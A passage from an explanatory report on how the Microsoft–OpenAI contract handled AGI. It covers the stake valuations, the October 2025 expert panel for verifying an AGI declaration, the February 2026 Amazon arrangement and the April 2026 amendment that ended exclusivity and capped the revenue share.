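Before the intellectual-property dispute, Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to lead its own AI work, had complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology, according to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting. Microsoft's teams reportedly struggled to understand how OpenAI had got its models to reason step by step. Microsoft already had broad contractual rights, but these difficulties gave it reason to want more precise ones.

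One person with knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the AGI clause was a "negotiating chit". In Futurism's fuller quotation, the person called it a threat but "more like mutually assured destruction", because OpenAI would be unable to raise money again unless the matter was resolved by the end of the year. OpenAI could use the clause to make Microsoft uneasy about keeping the old contract, but if it refused to compromise, it risked losing the restructuring it was bargaining for.

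On 11 September the companies signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's three-sentence public statement (2025) called it "non-binding", said a definitive agreement was still to come, and gave no terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* noted that the AGI clause remained uncertain. The court filings show that the memorandum was more substantial than the statement suggested. According to GeekWire, it set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent and gave the companies 45 days, until 26 October, to finish the agreement. They closed the deal on 28 October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

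### The price of Microsoft's stake

The companies had hired banks in 2024 to help work out how large a stake Microsoft should have in the new OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to court filings cited by GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion, about twice the top of that range.

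Each bank's estimate suited its client, with Microsoft's bank giving the lower figure. Microsoft was exchanging a capped right to profits for shares, and the value of a capped right does not rise in proportion to the value of the company. The more OpenAI was worth, the smaller the stake Microsoft should get in exchange. For example, if the right was worth $60 billion and OpenAI was worth $150 billion, near the middle of Morgan Stanley's range, Microsoft should get 40 percent of the shares. At Goldman's figure it should get 17 percent. In reality the value of the right would also have depended on OpenAI's prospects.

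In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which is within Morgan Stanley's range. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion before its new money was counted, well above that range. Part of the gap between the two banks' figures may therefore come from when each did its work. By the time the deal closed, OpenAI's implied valuation was $500 billion, more than either bank's figure.

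According to Criddle and colleagues, the companies had discussed stakes for Microsoft ranging from 20 to 49 percent, a difference of $87 billion at OpenAI's $300 billion valuation at the time. In June The Information, citing a person who had spoken to OpenAI executives, reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to accept about 33 percent and give up its rights to future profits. By late August the Financial Times expected a stake of 30 to 35 percent. The memorandum's 32.5 percent was very close to what OpenAI had reportedly proposed. In October OpenAI (2025) confirmed that Microsoft's stake was 32.5 percent before recent funding rounds diluted it to about 27 percent.

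### How much of the conflict was about AGI

Equity was the largest dispute by dollar value in the first half of the year. The $87 billion range was more than twice Microsoft's projected revenue share through 2030 and far larger than the price of Windsurf. The talks began with the size of the stake and then broadened into a renegotiation of the whole relationship, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. By August the likely stake had narrowed to a range of five percentage points, but the API, the intellectual property and the AGI clause were still unresolved.

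The equity dispute was linked to the AGI clause, which determined how long Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology. In May, Microsoft had offered to accept less equity in exchange for longer access. This helps explain why it settled for roughly the stake OpenAI had proposed, since the October agreement also extended its access beyond both 2030 and AGI.

The conflict was more about who could declare AGI than about the technology itself. Nadella publicly dismissed claims that AGI was near, and if he believed what he said, he had little reason to fear losing access because OpenAI had actually built it by 2030. But he had good reason to fear that OpenAI's board would say it had. Microsoft could reduce that risk without defining AGI, either by keeping its licence after a declaration or by giving someone other than OpenAI's board the final decision.

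## The expert panel of October 2025 and the end of the clause in April 2026

Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, AGI would no longer cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models. Reaching AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. However, OpenAI's board could no longer trigger these changes alone, because an outside panel had to confirm any declaration of AGI. Six months later the companies removed most of these consequences.

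### The October terms

The companies announced the terms in a joint post but did not publish the contract. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in the new public benefit corporation was worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Nothing in the announcement made the shares or the Azure purchases depend on AGI.

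Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what the guardrails were or who would judge them. If OpenAI could withhold a model on safety grounds, it could limit Microsoft's access without a ruling on AGI.

The agreement set a separate end date for Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models: when the panel verified AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research IP did not include a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning it, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. After AGI, Microsoft's engineers could therefore have run and adapted a finished OpenAI model without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

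In online notes on the deal, Lockwood found the line between research IP and other IP unclear, partly because research IP included "models intended for internal deployment or research only" but excluded weights. Suppose OpenAI built AGI, the panel verified it, and OpenAI used the system only to help its own researchers. Microsoft's research rights would have ended at verification, so it might have had no claim on the system until OpenAI turned it into a product. On this reading, OpenAI could still have kept AGI itself from Microsoft, as the original clause was meant to allow.

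Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API would last until AGI. Accounts differ on whether there was also a fixed end date. In *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, Edwards (2025) described the exclusive partnership as extended through 2032, but the announcement gives that date only for the licence itself, not its exclusivity. In a summary of Microsoft's October 2025 earnings, VectorShift wrote that API exclusivity and the revenue share both ran through "AGI or 2030". The announcement gives no such end date, but one is plausible, since without it OpenAI would have had to share its revenue indefinitely if AGI never came.

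According to the announcement, the revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread "over a longer period of time". This may mean OpenAI would still have owed Microsoft money after verification.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which ended the reported bar on doing so before 2030. If it used OpenAI's IP for this before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, which were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The news analysis *OpenAI has an AGI problem* counted this freedom among the deal's most significant changes, because Microsoft could now compete with OpenAI to build AGI.

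### How the panel would have worked

The companies mentioned the panel in only one sentence of their announcement, as TechRadar pointed out. They did not say who would sit on it, who would appoint the members, what standard of proof it would use, how long it could take or whether either company could appeal. They also did not say which definition of AGI it would apply. The charter definition is the most likely candidate, because the profit test lost its basis when the profit caps were removed.

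These details could have decided the outcome. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who has the deciding vote if the first two disagree. That method would have been harder to use here because many people qualified to judge a frontier AI system work or recently worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor.

The standard of proof would have mattered most in a close case. Suppose a model outperformed people at 55 percent of economically valuable work by one reasonable count and 45 percent by another. A panel that only had to find AGI more likely than not might have confirmed the declaration, while one that required clear proof would have rejected it.

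Delay would have favoured Microsoft, since OpenAI had to keep sharing its revenue until the panel reached a decision. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year, and a 20 percent share of that is more than $330 million a month. Without a deadline, the panel could have spent a year testing the model, and at that rate OpenAI would have paid Microsoft about $4 billion in the meantime.

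The panel also had no announced power to act before OpenAI declared AGI. It could stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too early but could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. The companies did not specify who at OpenAI would make the declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit foundation still controlled the PBC, but the announcement refers only to "OpenAI" and not to either board.

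Even so, the panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board. Experts with access to the model could have tested it, and would probably have decided sooner than a judge and jury.

Neither company appears to have named any panel members, and OpenAI does not appear to have made a formal declaration of AGI. Altman's podcast remark that "we built AGI" seems to have had no effect on the contract. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that Microsoft's exclusive licence and revenue share, which a verified declaration would have ended, were still in force.

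### Who stood to gain from a declaration

Under the new terms, a verified AGI declaration would have saved OpenAI a fifth of its revenue and let it sell its API through other clouds. Microsoft would have lost income but could still have offered its customers OpenAI's newest released models.

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would have offset part of the lost income. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of revenue but owned 27 percent of a company that was a dollar richer. Its net loss would have been about 73 cents, ignoring tax and differences between classes of shareholder.

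A premature declaration had also become a much weaker threat, because almost nothing would change until the panel agreed. It might even have helped Microsoft and hurt OpenAI. Under the announced terms, the revenue share and research rights depended on the panel *verifying* AGI, but the limits on Microsoft's computing applied only before AGI was *declared*. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post, but if the contract used the same wording, OpenAI's declaration would have lifted those limits even if the panel later rejected it.

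OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early if it could convince the panel. Microsoft's research rights would end on a fixed date anyway, so the later the declaration, the less it would shorten them. Microsoft had the opposite interest in most respects, unless its own AGI project reached the computing limits.

### Amazon and the February statement

The next dispute was over cloud exclusivity. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that covers Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity using Amazon's Trainium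 chips.

On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement explaining how this fitted with their own agreement. They wrote that the October terms had not changed and that they had always contemplated partnerships like the one with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and its revenue share included money OpenAI earned through other cloud providers.

The companies added that the definition of AGI and "the process for determining if it has been achieved" were unchanged. This confirms that the panel was still part of the agreement four months after its announcement. The companies were comparing their terms with those of October 2025, so the definition may not have been the one from 2019.

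They did not explain why they brought up AGI. One likely reason is that Azure's exclusivity would end at AGI, so Amazon stood to gain from an early declaration. Microsoft's shareholders might reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI had negotiated an easier way to make one.

The statement also described Azure's exclusivity more narrowly than the October announcement had. The exclusivity covered "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, including stateless requests that came through Amazon. Agents often need to remember a customer's earlier work, and the wording seems to have allowed AWS to host services that do this. Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal, Directions on Microsoft reported, but did not go to court.

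OpenAI could have escaped Azure's exclusivity by declaring AGI and persuading the panel. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to give it up.

### The April amendment

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally be available on Azure first. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

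The companies did not disclose the cap. In the analyst note *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), the financial data company PitchBook estimates it at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. At the 20 percent rate given in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, $38 billion corresponds to $190 billion of revenue. If PitchBook's estimates are right, the payments would stop about two years before the 2030 end date, and Microsoft would then benefit from OpenAI's further growth only as a shareholder and a supplier of computing.

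The announcement does not mention AGI, but several observers took it as the end of the clause. Willison called the clause "now-deceased", and eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* (2026) described the new arrangement as "a lot less weird". The financial news site finanzen.at reported that the deal removed conditions tied to milestones such as AGI.

Their reading follows from comparing the two announcements. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to the API and the revenue share. In April the companies ended both forms of exclusivity immediately and gave the revenue share a fixed end date and a cap. "Technology progress" almost certainly refers to AGI, because the October announcement made the payments depend on no other technical achievement.

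Under the October agreement, AGI would also end Microsoft's research rights and the computing limits on its own AGI work. The April announcement does not address either provision. An amendment normally leaves the terms it does not change in force. If this one did, the contract still provides for the panel, and a verified declaration could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030.

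But the companies may have changed these terms without announcing it. They said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and keeping an expert panel just to decide when research rights end would work against that. They might have set a fixed end date for the research rights, or Microsoft might have given up those rights. The announcement mentions a licence only for "models and products", which would fit any of these possibilities.

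Later filings have not settled whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's IP cover research methods. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to 30 June, describes the rights only as "including models and infrastructure". Neither that description nor the note on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI mentions AGI. According to the note, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from the partnership that year, including the revenue share. This was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. Its stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25 percent after OpenAI raised more money.

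OpenAI's stock market filing could reveal more. *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026. Companies that file this way must publish the document before they sell shares, and usually have to attach their most important contracts, although they can redact parts of them. Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026), a Russian news item from November, reported that OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027.

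### A declaration on 1 January 2027

The table shows what would happen to Microsoft under each version of the contract if OpenAI declared on 1 January 2027 that it had built AGI. The first column assumes that a declaration under the charter definition took effect without the profit test, the account that best fits the evidence. The two October columns assume that the panel decides on the day of the declaration.

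| | Before October 2025 | October 2025, panel confirms | October 2025, panel rejects | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models already released** | Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft keeps them | Keeps them through 2032 | Keeps them through 2032 | Keeps them through 2032 |
| **Models released later** | Loses access | Gets them through 2032, with safety guardrails | Gets them through 2032 | Gets them through 2032 |
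| **Research methods** | Probably loses access | Loses access at once | Keeps access through 2030 | Not disclosed |
| **Exclusive licence and API** | Probably end | End | Continue | Already ended in April 2026 |
| **Revenue share** | Unclear | Ends, though some delayed payments may remain | Continues | Continues through 2030 or until the cap |
| **Microsoft's own AGI work** | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Allowed, without computing limits | Allowed; limits may have ended with the declaration | Probably allowed; limits not disclosed |

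If the old contract also required OpenAI to pass the profit test, the first column would change completely, because Microsoft would keep all its rights until OpenAI passed it.

Under the October terms, the panel's decision would matter mainly for money and exclusivity. If the panel rejected OpenAI's declaration of AGI, Microsoft would keep its research access for up to four more years and continue to receive revenue payments. Under the April terms, the same declaration would not change the payments, and OpenAI would already be free to sell its models through Amazon or Google.

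A business using Microsoft's Copilot would notice the difference mainly under the oldest contract, because Microsoft might have been unable to offer OpenAI's next model and might even have had to replace the current one. Under both later versions, Copilot could keep using OpenAI's released models through 2032, whatever the panel decided.
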